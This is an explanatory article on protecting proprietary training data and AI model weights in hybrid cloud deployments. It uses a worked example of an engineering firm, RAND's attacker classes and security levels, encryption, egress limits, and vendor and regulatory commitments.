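# Security of proprietary datasets and model weights in hybrid cloud deployments: threats, access controls and evidence

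## How proprietary datasets and model weights are stored and used in a hybrid cloud

A hybrid cloud connects an organisation's own computers to computers it rents from a public provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. *Account for Complexities Introduced by Hybrid Cloud and Multi-Cloud Environments* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), defines the private part, usually called on-premises, as used by a single company and the public part as shared by many organisations. *Hybrid cloud*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the parts stay distinct while common technology lets data and applications move between them.

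Organisations that build or adapt their own AI models move two kinds of valuable files through a hybrid cloud. A proprietary dataset is data, such as patient records or source code, that an organisation holds privately and uses to train, tune, test or feed a model. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its owner's consent. A 2024 report on AI security by RAND, a US research organisation, focuses on weights because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief can use the model almost without restraint.

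### A worked deployment

A hypothetical engineering firm keeps 20 terabytes (TB) of inspection reports, drawings and correspondence on servers in its own building. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) with 70 billion parameters, or learned numbers. It rents servers with graphics processors (GPUs) from a public cloud and tunes the model there, continuing its training on the firm's own reports. Staff use the tuned model through the cloud. One customer, a power utility, also wants the model but will not send its documents outside, so the firm installs a second deployment in the utility's building. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), AI laboratories face similar requests from customers who insist on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders.

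In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weight file for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a cheap portable drive. The dataset is about 143 times as large. In *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of how providers run large language models, Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) put current models at tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, so this example is typical.

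The firm makes many copies of its data and model on the way from raw reports to a running model. Engineers clean the reports, removing duplicates and unreadable scans; suppose 10 TB remains. A transfer job copies the cleaned data into a bucket, a named container for files in cloud storage. The training servers read the same data many times, so each keeps a cache on its local disk. Hardware faults are routine on clusters of this scale, so every few hours the training software saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model, to avoid restarting from the beginning. A checkpoint with the weights alone takes 140 GB. One from which training can resume takes 840 GB, because the widely used Adam method also keeps two running averages for every parameter, and storing these and the weights at four bytes each takes 12 bytes per parameter.

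When training ends, the firm picks the best checkpoint and places it in a registry, a catalogue of model versions. Each serving host (a machine that answers users' requests) fetches the weights from the registry when it starts, then loads them into its GPU memory. According to Noor and colleagues, this transfer delays start-up by tens of seconds to minutes.

The table below assumes ten weight-only checkpoints, four serving hosts in the cloud and two at the utility.

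| Copy | Place and size | People who can read it | Software that can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | On-premises file servers, 20 TB | Inspectors and office staff; storage administrators | Business applications, search tools, the cleaning job |
| Cleaned data | On-premises, 10 TB, and a cloud bucket, 10 TB | Data engineers; cloud administrators with read rights | Transfer job, training job |
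| Training caches | Local disks of rented GPU servers, up to 10 TB | Engineers who can log in to those servers | Training job, and other programs with enough rights on the same server |
| Checkpoints | Cloud bucket, 1.4 TB | Machine-learning engineers | Training job, evaluation scripts |
| Registry | Cloud storage, 140 GB per version | Release engineers | Deployment software, every serving host |
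| Cloud serving hosts | Disk and GPU memory, 140 GB each | Host administrators | Serving software |
| Utility's serving hosts | Disk and GPU memory, 140 GB each | The utility's administrators | Serving software, the host's operating system |
| Backups | A second location, 20 TB of raw data and 140 GB of weights | Backup administrators | Backup software, which reads everything it protects |
| Logs | Both sides, comparatively small | Support, security and monitoring staff | Logging and monitoring tools |

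On these assumptions, a firm with 20 TB of private data stores 60 TB in total, before counting caches, and keeps 18 copies of a single weight file. Some copies are unintended. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising RAND's catalogue of attacks on weights, includes the case where a wrong setting creates extra copies that nobody monitors.

Even small logs can contain sensitive data. A training script that prints a few examples for debugging writes private reports into a log, and a serving log may hold whatever staff pasted into their questions. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* (2026) recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. This gives investigators evidence that an intruder could not edit, but it also means that a private report that slips into a log stays there. The recommendations also cover discarded hardware, since old disks can still hold data or weights.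 The cloud provider handles disposal of its own disks, the firm handles the on-premises servers, and the utility handles the machines in its building.

Serving spreads model weights across more locations than training does. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, explains that providers serve models from rented and shared machines in many locations and load the same unchanged file for millions of requests. Training checkpoints go stale within hours, whereas a serving host holds the finished weights, possibly for months.

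### Control plane, data plane and identities

A cloud provider offers two kinds of interface to the firm's files. The control plane creates, lists, changes and deletes resources, and the data plane reads and writes their contents. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* places creating a storage bucket in the control plane and getting an object out of the bucket in the data plane. This distinction matters for theft because rights in one plane can be used to gain rights in the other. An administrator who cannot download the weight file, but can edit the policy that lists its permitted readers, could add themselves to the list and then download it.

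Starting a server is also a control-plane action, during which AWS generates credentials for the new server. Those credentials are a machine identity, an account or key that software uses in place of a person. The firm's training server needs one to read the bucket of cleaned data and to write checkpoints. The transfer job, deployment software, backup software and cloud serving hosts each have their own. Every row of the table includes software readers, and most of them run through the night. Software can't confirm a sign-in on a second device as a person can, so an intruder who takes over the training server can generally do whatever the server's identity permits. Firms can reduce this risk with just-in-time access, in which a system grants permission on request for a short period.

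People use linked accounts to sign in to the on-premises and cloud parts of a hybrid cloud. Most organisations that started with their own servers keep staff accounts in an on-premises directory. Directory synchronisation software copies those accounts into the cloud's identity service, often along with a value derived from each password, so that one username and password work for both. With federation, the cloud instead accepts a signed statement from the organisation's identity server that the person has already signed in. When someone leaves the organisation, a single deletion can close all their accounts.

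The link also lets intrusions spread between on-premises and cloud systems. The NSA warns that intruders often target identity servers because credentials taken from them can give access to both. Moving accounts to a cloud-based identity service makes users' activity easier to see, but the firm then depends on the vendor, and the service may become a single point of failure for all its accounts. Each provider also defines roles in its own way, so the firm has to rewrite its access rules for each environment and can miss a rule that grants too much access.

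### Encryption and key services

Encryption in transit protects data while it crosses a network, normally through TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. Encryption at rest protects data on disk. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* for organisations deploying AI (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), recommends both for model weights.

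Large cloud providers manage encryption at rest through a key service, which creates keys, holds them and decides who may use them. The usual scheme is envelope encryption, in which one key locks the file and a master key locks that key. When the firm's training job saves a checkpoint to a bucket that uses AWS's key service, AWS describes the following steps:

1. The storage service asks the key service for a new data key.
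2. The key service generates the data key, encrypts a copy of it under the master key, and returns both the plain and the encrypted version.
3. The storage service encrypts the checkpoint with the plain data key and then removes that key from memory as soon as it can.
4. It stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted checkpoint.

To read the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts the key and returns it. The storage service then uses it to decrypt the file, so the key service handles only a short key rather than 140 GB of data. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, customers cannot download the symmetric master keys that the key service generates, but it does provide data keys for use elsewhere. The firm can also disable a master key, which blocks later decryption of every file it protects but does not affect copies that someone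 has already downloaded.

Suppose an intruder steals the training server's credentials and requests a checkpoint. The storage service checks whether this identity may read the file, and the key service checks whether it may decrypt it. Both allow the request because the training job needs the same permissions. The storage service then decrypts the file and sends it, so the intruder receives 140 GB of usable weights without handling a key. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* states that, for anyone with valid credentials and permission, "there is no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects". A presigned link, a web address that carries its own authorisation, also works the same way on encrypted files for anyone who has it. Encryption in transit helps the intruder by hiding the contents of the download from the firm's own network monitoring.

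Encryption at rest protects data from a thief who steals the disk, but does little against one who takes over an account. It protects somewhat more if the firm uses its own master key and lets fewer identities decrypt data than can read from storage. A storage administrator who has read rights but no right to decrypt then cannot see the data. Since January 2023, AWS has automatically encrypted every new upload to its storage service with keys it manages itself, but this default does not require a separate permission to decrypt. An AWS customer can therefore truthfully say that its data is encrypted at rest without having taken any precautions of its own.

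Each decryption request to a key service also leaves an entry in an audit log. Heavy users can switch on a bucket-level key to reduce these requests, which AWS says can lower their cost by up to 99 percent, but the log entries then identify the bucket instead of the individual file. If a bucket holds ten checkpoints and some test results, an investigator could tell from these entries that someone had read from the bucket, but not whether they had read the final weights.

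Neither form of encryption covers data in use. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a prompt sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it. The weights do too. On the utility's machines, this exposes both to the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and any administrator with full rights, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. NVIDIA sells hardware that addresses the problem, but its list is not controversial. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use by running a workload in encrypted memory that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator.

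An intermediate option is to encrypt the weights inside the file itself. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format that does this, so someone who copies the whole file still cannot load the model without the key. The intruder described above received a decrypted file from the storage service. With *CryptoTensors*, that intruder would also need to reach the serving software or the key. The serving host must still decrypt the weights to run them.

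### How the two assets differ

A thief can stop copying the firm's dataset at any point and keep what has arrived, but needs nearly all of the weight file to use the model. One per cent of the dataset is 200 GB, more than the whole weight file, and contains thousands of complete reports, any of which might interest a competitor or embarrass a client. One per cent of the weights is 1.4 GB and cannot be used on its own. Language models write one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and Noor and colleagues describe how the hardware has to load all the parameters for each token. A missing block therefore spoils the calculation for every answer.

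The reports and the weight file also differ in who needs to read them. Inspectors write the reports and consult them daily, so the firm cannot lock them away without stopping work. Hardly anybody needs the weight file, because staff send the model questions through an interface and only the serving software opens the file. In principle, the firm could bring the number of human readers close to zero and few people would notice. RAND made a related point in 2026, that an AI developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas its research insights are spread across code, documents and conversations. Practice can be far less centralised. The worked example has 18 copies of the weights, and a server in the utility's building is outside the firm's central systems.

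The contrast is weaker for this firm than for a laboratory that trained its model from scratch. The base model is public, so a thief with most of the tuned file could fill the gaps with published weights and get a partly working model. Many firms also tune with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that they train while keeping the original weights fixed. An adapter may have under one per cent as many weights as the model, which here means less than 1.4 GB. If the firm had used an adapter, its secret would be a file small enough to send by ordinary file transfer, and the size of the full model would not protect it.

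*CloakLM* holds that a competitor can reuse or serve stolen weights "at negligible marginal cost". The cost is negligible compared with that of training, but running the model still takes GPUs with more than 140 GB of combined memory, plus working memory for each conversation, which Noor and colleagues put at tens of gigabytes for long ones. These requirements would deter a casual thief but not a company. A thief with the tuned weights may also recover some of the reports. RAND lists the extraction of sensitive information from AI models among the risks it wants organisations to reduce.

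### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers and their customers divide security between them under the shared responsibility model. The NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes how the split varies across three kinds of service. With infrastructure services, such as the firm's rented GPU servers, the provider secures the physical machines and keeps customers apart from one another, while the firm is responsible for the operating system, the training software and the network rules. With platform services, such as managed storage, the provider also takes on the operating system and the platform software, and the firm must configure the service properly and secure its own code. With finished software, such as hosted email, the provider secures the application too. In all three, the customer typically remains responsible for its data, accounts and access policies.

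Those things let the intruder in the earlier example steal a checkpoint, even though the provider's systems worked as designed. The NSA observes that customers often assume the provider covers more than it does, and the provider has no duty to detect that someone is exploiting a customer's mistake. Cloud platforms carry out configuration requests automatically, so no one at the provider checks whether a bucket of private reports should be public. Customers, in turn, usually cannot test the provider's underlying infrastructure and must rely on outside assessors.

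No such model governs the machines at the utility. The firm's contract says what the utility may do with the weights, but the utility's administrators can read them. According to Help Net Security, once weights leave the builder's data centre, the builder has no technical means of enforcing the contract. It reports on a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps the weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the builder has approved.

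### Three common patterns

Some organisations avoid hybrid deployment of their proprietary data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relaying a report by The Information, cites Northrop Grumman, an aerospace company that runs open models on servers with no outside connection. Novo Nordisk, a drug maker, uses Anthropic's Claude for some tasks but keeps proprietary data away from it. Organisations that combine their own machines with a cloud tend to follow one of three patterns, which differ in which asset moves between the two.

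**Training in the cloud on local data.** The engineering firm takes this approach, which sends the dataset to the cloud. Companies choose it because GPUs are expensive to own and a tuning run may last only days. The NSA advises organisations to limit traffic between environments to the paths that daily business requires, and warns that a misconfigured network can let a breach spread between cloud accounts and perhaps back on-premises. A more mundane risk is that the 10 TB in the bucket remains after the training run unless somebody deletes it, and the person who knew why it was there may have moved to another project.

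In an overflow deployment, an organisation runs its model on its own servers and starts extra hosts in the cloud when demand peaks. NIST calls this "cloud bursting" and uses it as its example of what a hybrid cloud makes possible. The weights go to the cloud, along with whatever users type during the peak. A host cannot answer until it has loaded the 140 GB of weights, so operators have a good reason to keep a copy in cloud storage. A firm that does this has a copy in the cloud all year, even if it needs the extra hosts for only ten days. It also needs a machine identity with permission to start servers at any hour.

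**A vendor can run its closed model on the customer's machines**, which keeps the customer's data on site but sends the vendor's weights there. This arrangement is new for the strongest models. When Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro would run on-premises, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described it as the first proprietary frontier model to do so, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing comparable for their latest models. Claude models have since become available inside customers' own data centres for the first time, through AWS AI Factories, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), published on 2 December. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models are joining them.

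The customer supplies the building and the power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Prompts and answers stay on site. According to Amazon, model providers cannot see customers' content, and the design gives AWS operators no access to the processors that run the model. Google also relies on hardware isolation, and Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* covers protecting both the weights and the prompts while they are in use. These are the vendors' own accounts, but they do show that a vendor willing to place its model weights in a customer's building wants to keep control of the machine that holds them. The engineering firm did not keep that control at the utility.

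On-premises deployments are also less separate from the cloud than they seem. AWS manages each AI Factory through its parent cloud region with the usual administrative tools, so the accounts that administer the model are in the cloud even though the model runs on the customer's site. According to Business Quarter, only the data plane stays on site, unless the customer connects it to outside services.

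## Expert threat models and the security levels built on them

The engineering firm in the worked example cannot guard all 18 copies of its weight file equally well, so it needs some idea of who might try to steal them and how. Incident records are a poor guide, because known thefts of valuable models are rare and intelligence agencies do not announce theirs. Security planners rely instead on the judgement of people who have carried out attacks or defended against them. For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and five co-authors collected such judgements and used them to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

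### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 people for its report (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen held senior posts at companies that build the most capable models, eight of them in information security. Six were government specialists in national security, and six came from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at companies building the most capable models, and two were insider-threat specialists.

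From these interviews and the literature, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated or private networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that never became public.

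RAND then scored how likely five classes of attacker, labelled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity", were to succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. Experts criticised draft scores and debated them in workshops. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave only ranges or comments, and RAND set aside opinions that known incidents contradicted. The last two columns below tally these scores.

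| Class | Scale of a typical operation | Vectors with more than a 20% chance | Vectors with a 60% chance or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 10 of 38 | 0 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 29 | 13 |
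| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | 37 | 18 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | 38 | 29 |

A lone professional has a 60 per cent chance with only two vectors: exploiting software that the victim has not updated, and tricking employees. For a crime syndicate the number jumps to 13, including exposed credentials, tampered software packages and bribery. Insiders share a class with syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although an insider may have little hacking skill and relies on access they already hold. Nine vectors, among them armed break-in and placing an agent as a job candidate, score 1 for every class below OC4. (RAND's text puts this number at eight, and a summary graphic at about a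 dozen.)

RAND's scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary commercial security and that the attacker is the most capable in its class. A step counts as a success if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, so a 5 for social engineering (manipulating employees) does not mean an 80 per cent chance of losing the model. A score of 1, which RAND describes as "likely infeasible", also covers attacks with a 10 per cent chance of success, and ten independent attempts at such an attack would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, and it estimates that leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

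The interviews add knowledge of secret attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known incidents would understate what states can do. However, outsiders cannot check this testimony. The experts also agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their views on model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND's scores for it run from 1 for criminals to 3 for the most capable states, and a middling score may not match any expert's opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they disputed, so silence on a vector could mean agreement or no view. The scores are useful for ranking attackers and for finding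 routes that a security team has overlooked, but they are not frequencies and cannot be converted into a yearly probability of theft.

### Routes that a hybrid deployment widens

RAND looked at five settings in which an organisation has to protect a model, including on-premises deployment by a separate organisation. It did not score hybrid clouds separately, but several of its attack vectors depend on features that hybrid deployments have more of.

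Extra copies are the clearest case, with criminal groups scoring 3 for finding a less secure copy and both state classes scoring 5. RAND means backups and researchers' local copies that the security team has neglected, as well as forgotten leftovers such as training checkpoints. One of its examples from outside AI is Uber, where attackers reached user data through database backups in a system that was not in live use. The engineering firm produces such copies in its normal work.

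An intruder with a first foothold usually looks for better credentials. RAND scores this "expanding illegitimate access" at 3 for a lone professional and 5 for a syndicate. The intruder can then use directory synchronisation to move from the office into the cloud. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of defence may have "break glass" accounts, which skip the usual checks in an emergency. RAND is particularly concerned about these accounts because they often give access to the most sensitive material. A hybrid firm needs them both on its premises and in the cloud, in case the link between the two fails. Exposed credentials score 3 even for amateurs. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub contain a secret such as a key or password. Every scheduled job that moves data between the firm's premises and the cloud needs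 a credential, and a hurried engineer may well paste it into the script.

Older sign-in routes get lower scores, 2 for syndicates and 4 for the strongest states, but RAND observes that organisations tend to neglect them. Attackers broke into the software company Citrix by trying common passwords through an old email protocol. A firm that began with its own servers probably still runs a few such protocols, and its cloud sign-in rules will not cover them.

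The firm is also exposed through other people's buildings and suppliers. It doesn't control the utility's server room, and physical access to a machine scores 3 for a syndicate. RAND includes cleaners and maintenance staff among those who could plug something in. Vendors with access to an organisation's information score only 2 for syndicates, but the services an organisation uses score 4. A hybrid firm adds several of these, including an identity provider, synchronisation software and the equipment that links the two networks. In 2022, intruders entered the identity company Okta through one of its vendors and from there could reach 366 of its customers.

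Configuration mistakes score 2 for amateurs and no more than 3 even for the strongest states, probably because a budget of $1 billion cannot make a victim leave a database open. A firm that writes separate access rules for its own servers and for each cloud has more chances to make such a mistake. Attackers can also find these mistakes in bulk by automatic scanning. In 2017, they held to ransom nearly 23,000 databases that their owners had left without a password.

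### What each security level requires

Each level describes a system that would probably withstand the attacker class with the same number. For SL5, RAND claims only that one could plausibly argue the system would withstand most operations by that class. RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters, then adjusted the assignments with its experts. The levels are cumulative, and the table lists only some of the measures each one adds.

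| Level | Where the weights are | Who can reach them | Testing and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in an ordinary cloud, encrypted as far as practical | Relevant employees, using multi-factor authentication; text-message codes are acceptable | Internal review once a year; one security employee may be enough |
| SL2 | Only on servers, with keys in a key service; the organisation tracks copies | Employees with hardware security keys; a log that nobody can edit | Outside penetration test; qualified staff on call at all hours |
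| SL3 | A few centrally managed places, on machines shared with no other organisation | Users of interfaces that make copying hard; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Elite outside team that attacks with employee credentials; at least 24 security staff, or 5% of headcount if that is more |
| SL4 | A physically separate installation with hardware limits on what can leave | Users of specialised hardware; a wait of about 24 hours on changes to the interface | Regular attempts to smuggle weights out; about 100 security staff |
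| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use | People under supervision, without exception | Active search for unknown flaws; probably government help |

Deadlines for software updates also get shorter at higher security levels. Organisations have up to a month to update production systems at SL1, 21 days at SL2 and, for critical fixes, seven days at SL3. From SL3 upwards they need independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail: two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. At SL4 RAND adds confidential computing, which its experts overwhelmingly favoured, although in mid-2024 RAND did not think it was ready for production.

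RAND offers the levels as reference points and says explicitly that they are not a compliance standard. It considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disputed the details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5, with some thinking SL3 would stop any attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND did not build systems to these specifications and have people attack them, so SL4 in particular is an informed but untested proposal.

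The engineering firm could reach SL2 with some effort, mostly by issuing hardware keys, tracking its copies of the weights, setting up a log that cannot be edited and paying for an outside test. SL3 requires that no third-party service has access to the weights and that even authorised staff can read the file directly only on an isolated network. The utility's administrators can read the file, so that deployment fails SL3 whatever the firm does in the cloud. RAND also doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the isolation needed for SL4, though a specially arranged one might.

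RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and the same reasoning applies to copies. If the cloud copies met SL3 and the utility's copy met only SL1, a thief would target the utility's copy. The firm's most likely thieves, a competitor engaged in industrial espionage and a disgruntled employee, both belong to OC3. While the utility holds a readable copy, the firm can readily achieve only SL2, which is one level too low for these attackers. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

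### Fewer copies

RAND's rules on copying weights tighten with each level. At SL2 an organisation keeps weights off laptops, and either blocks improper copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3 researchers can no longer copy weights at will. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. RAND regards centralisation as a precondition for many other controls, which makes sense because an organisation can't monitor or rate-limit a copy it doesn't know about.

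The firm could cut its copies from 18 to nine by deleting nine of its ten checkpoints after choosing a release. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, this would reduce the annual chance of at least one being exposed from about 17 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Deleting nine of the ten checkpoints would help less than that, because all ten share one bucket and a single stolen credential opens them all. The number of separately administered places that hold the weights matters more than the number of files. The firm has five: the checkpoint bucket, the registry, the cloud serving hosts, the utility's hosts and the backup. Deleting nine checkpoints would leave all five, while emptying the bucket would remove one. Serving the utility from the firm's own cloud would remove another, but the utility has refused to send its documents outside.

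Security depends on how many people can access the weights as well as where the weights are kept. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output and 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. The disagreement is mostly about research laboratories, where staff need to examine models' internals and experiment on them. At the engineering firm, a handful of engineers might need that access, while everyone else only wants answers from the model.

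### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network or host in a given time. This makes model weights harder to steal because the files are large. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The firm's 140 GB file is 1,120 gigabits, so it takes 112 seconds to copy out at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a normal speed for a server.

| Speed out of the network | 140 GB of weights | 1 GB of chosen reports |
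|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 80 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 2.2 hours |
| 400 KB an hour | 40 years | 104 days |

A limit of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) still lets out nearly 4 TB over a year, or 28 copies of the file. The limit is useful because it slows the theft, giving the firm's security staff almost two weeks to notice it instead of less than two minutes. If nobody is watching the traffic, the limit only postpones the loss.

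RAND proposes much tighter limits. One SL3 option lets authorised users run any code on the weights, provided total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL4 the limit covers every connection and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables that cannot carry more. RAND suggests 5 per cent a year at SL4 and adds that the right threshold needs more research. For the engineering firm, 1 per cent is 1.4 GB a year, about 2,800 times slower than 1 Mbit/s.

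RAND's illustrative figures are not quite consistent. Its example of 400 KB an hour comes to 3.5 GB a year, which is well under 1 per cent of a 1 TB model but 2.5 per cent of the firm's smaller one. RAND also suggests giving approved researchers 1 GB of output a month on each of up to 50 accounts, which would total 600 GB a year if they used their full allowance. The figures indicate the scale of limit RAND has in mind, but an organisation would have to calculate its own.

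A thief can also compress the weights. Models usually still work well when each parameter is stored in four bits instead of sixteen, which would cut the firm's file to 35 GB and the transfer time at 1 Mbit/s to a little over three days. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. At a tenth of their size, the transfer would take about 31 hours. If the firm had tuned its model with a 1.4 GB adapter, the adapter would be the only secret part, and copying it would take about three hours.

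Egress limits protect datasets much less well than model weights. An intruder who knows what to look for can pick out 1 GB of valuable reports and remove it in 2.2 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Even a limit of 400 KB an hour lets out more than 60,000 words of plain text in that time. A limit tight enough to protect the reports would also stop inspectors from reading them. Egress limits suit the weights because hardly anybody needs to move them, but the firm has to protect the dataset by controlling who can open what.

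Experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over these limits. Some called them an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate users, and others called them both ineffective and very disruptive. Differences in scale might explain part of this disagreement. If 200 employees at the engineering firm each receive 20 answers a day of 3 KB, the model sends out 12 MB a day, or 4.4 GB a year. That is 3 per cent of the weight file, under the 5 per cent limit. A public service with a million such users would send out 60 GB a day, as much as the whole weight file every two or three days, so a limit on total volume would not help its owners detect theft. Such a service has to restrict the kind of output instead. For public use at SL3, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's answer.

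In a hybrid network, the limit must also apply everywhere data can leave. A cap on traffic from the training server won't stop an intruder who uses that server's stolen credentials to download a checkpoint directly from the storage service. The firm would need limits on the bucket, the registry, the serving hosts, the backup location and its office internet line. It has no authority to set one at the utility, where someone could copy the file to a portable drive anyway.

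The link between the office and the cloud is hard to cap because the firm needs it to be fast. Sending 10 TB of cleaned data to the cloud at 1 Mbit/s would take two and a half years. Limiting only traffic leaving the cloud solves this, since training data flows in while the weights should mostly stay there. Delivering a new model version to the utility then becomes an exception, and RAND's rule that several people approve each full copy is a sensible way to handle it. An organisation that trains on its own machines and rents extra cloud hosts at busy times has the opposite problem, because it needs to send weights out quickly when demand peaks.

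### Research know-how, and the missing scale for datasets

RAND's scale covers only model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended it to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, who each judged, yes or no, whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence would work. The researchers converted the vote totals to a five-point scale and compared attackers' strength with defenders' at each security level, which showed where a draft level was too weak or too strict.

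The result is a list of 44 vectors, grouped into the same nine categories, and a set of five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Six vectors are new, including reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, and coaxing information out of people in conversation. The experts ranked human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or manipulation of people, as the most serious category. An organisation must protect its weights to a suitable level before adding the insight measures. The lower levels are mostly good practice, while ISL4 and ISL5 involve isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

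Some of the experts' answers look more pessimistic than those from 2024. In the earlier study, tampered software components scored 1 for amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that every class of attacker can feasibly use tampered components, exposed credentials and configuration mistakes. Attacks on open-source software may have become easier in the two years between the reports. But the comparison does not establish a trend, because the studies considered different assets, the later experts voted yes or no, and a small panel's answers can shift for many reasons.

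Neither study sets security levels for proprietary datasets. RAND's 2024 study left out training data partly because AI laboratories often scrape it from public sources or buy it, and so do not control it exclusively. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition of an insight. The engineering firm's inspection reports are private and arguably worth more to a competitor than its lightly tuned model, but neither study covers them.

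The reports resemble insights more than weights, since many people need them and a fragment has value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main principle, which means giving each person and system only the part they need. The firm could keep each client's reports in a separate bucket with separate credentials, so that a stolen key exposes only one client. The training job weakens this protection somewhat because it has to read all the reports.

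Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that internal AI tools may reveal restricted information to unauthorized people. The model the firm installed at the utility carries the same risk because it was tuned on every client's reports. Leaving the most sensitive clients' reports out of the training set would protect those clients but make the model somewhat worse. Limits on network traffic could not prevent this kind of leak.

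### What developers and authorities have put in writing

In 2024 RAND found that AI companies' safety frameworks sorted models into risk levels, often by the attackers that a model's owner should keep out, but did not yet contain concrete security plans. The companies' 2025 documents were more specific. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale, recommending protection from about SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls for models that reached its High and Critical capability thresholds.

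These companies revise their frameworks often, so a customer should read the current version before relying on any of these commitments. The commitments also concern the companies' own models and barely cover copies on a customer's premises. A bank that runs a vendor's model in its own building would need its contract to provide those protections.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter addresses developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs it sets a security goal naming the attackers it means to keep out, which must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, and chooses measures to meet that goal. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and can demand information from them. The chapter would not normally apply to the engineering firm with its tuned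 open model.

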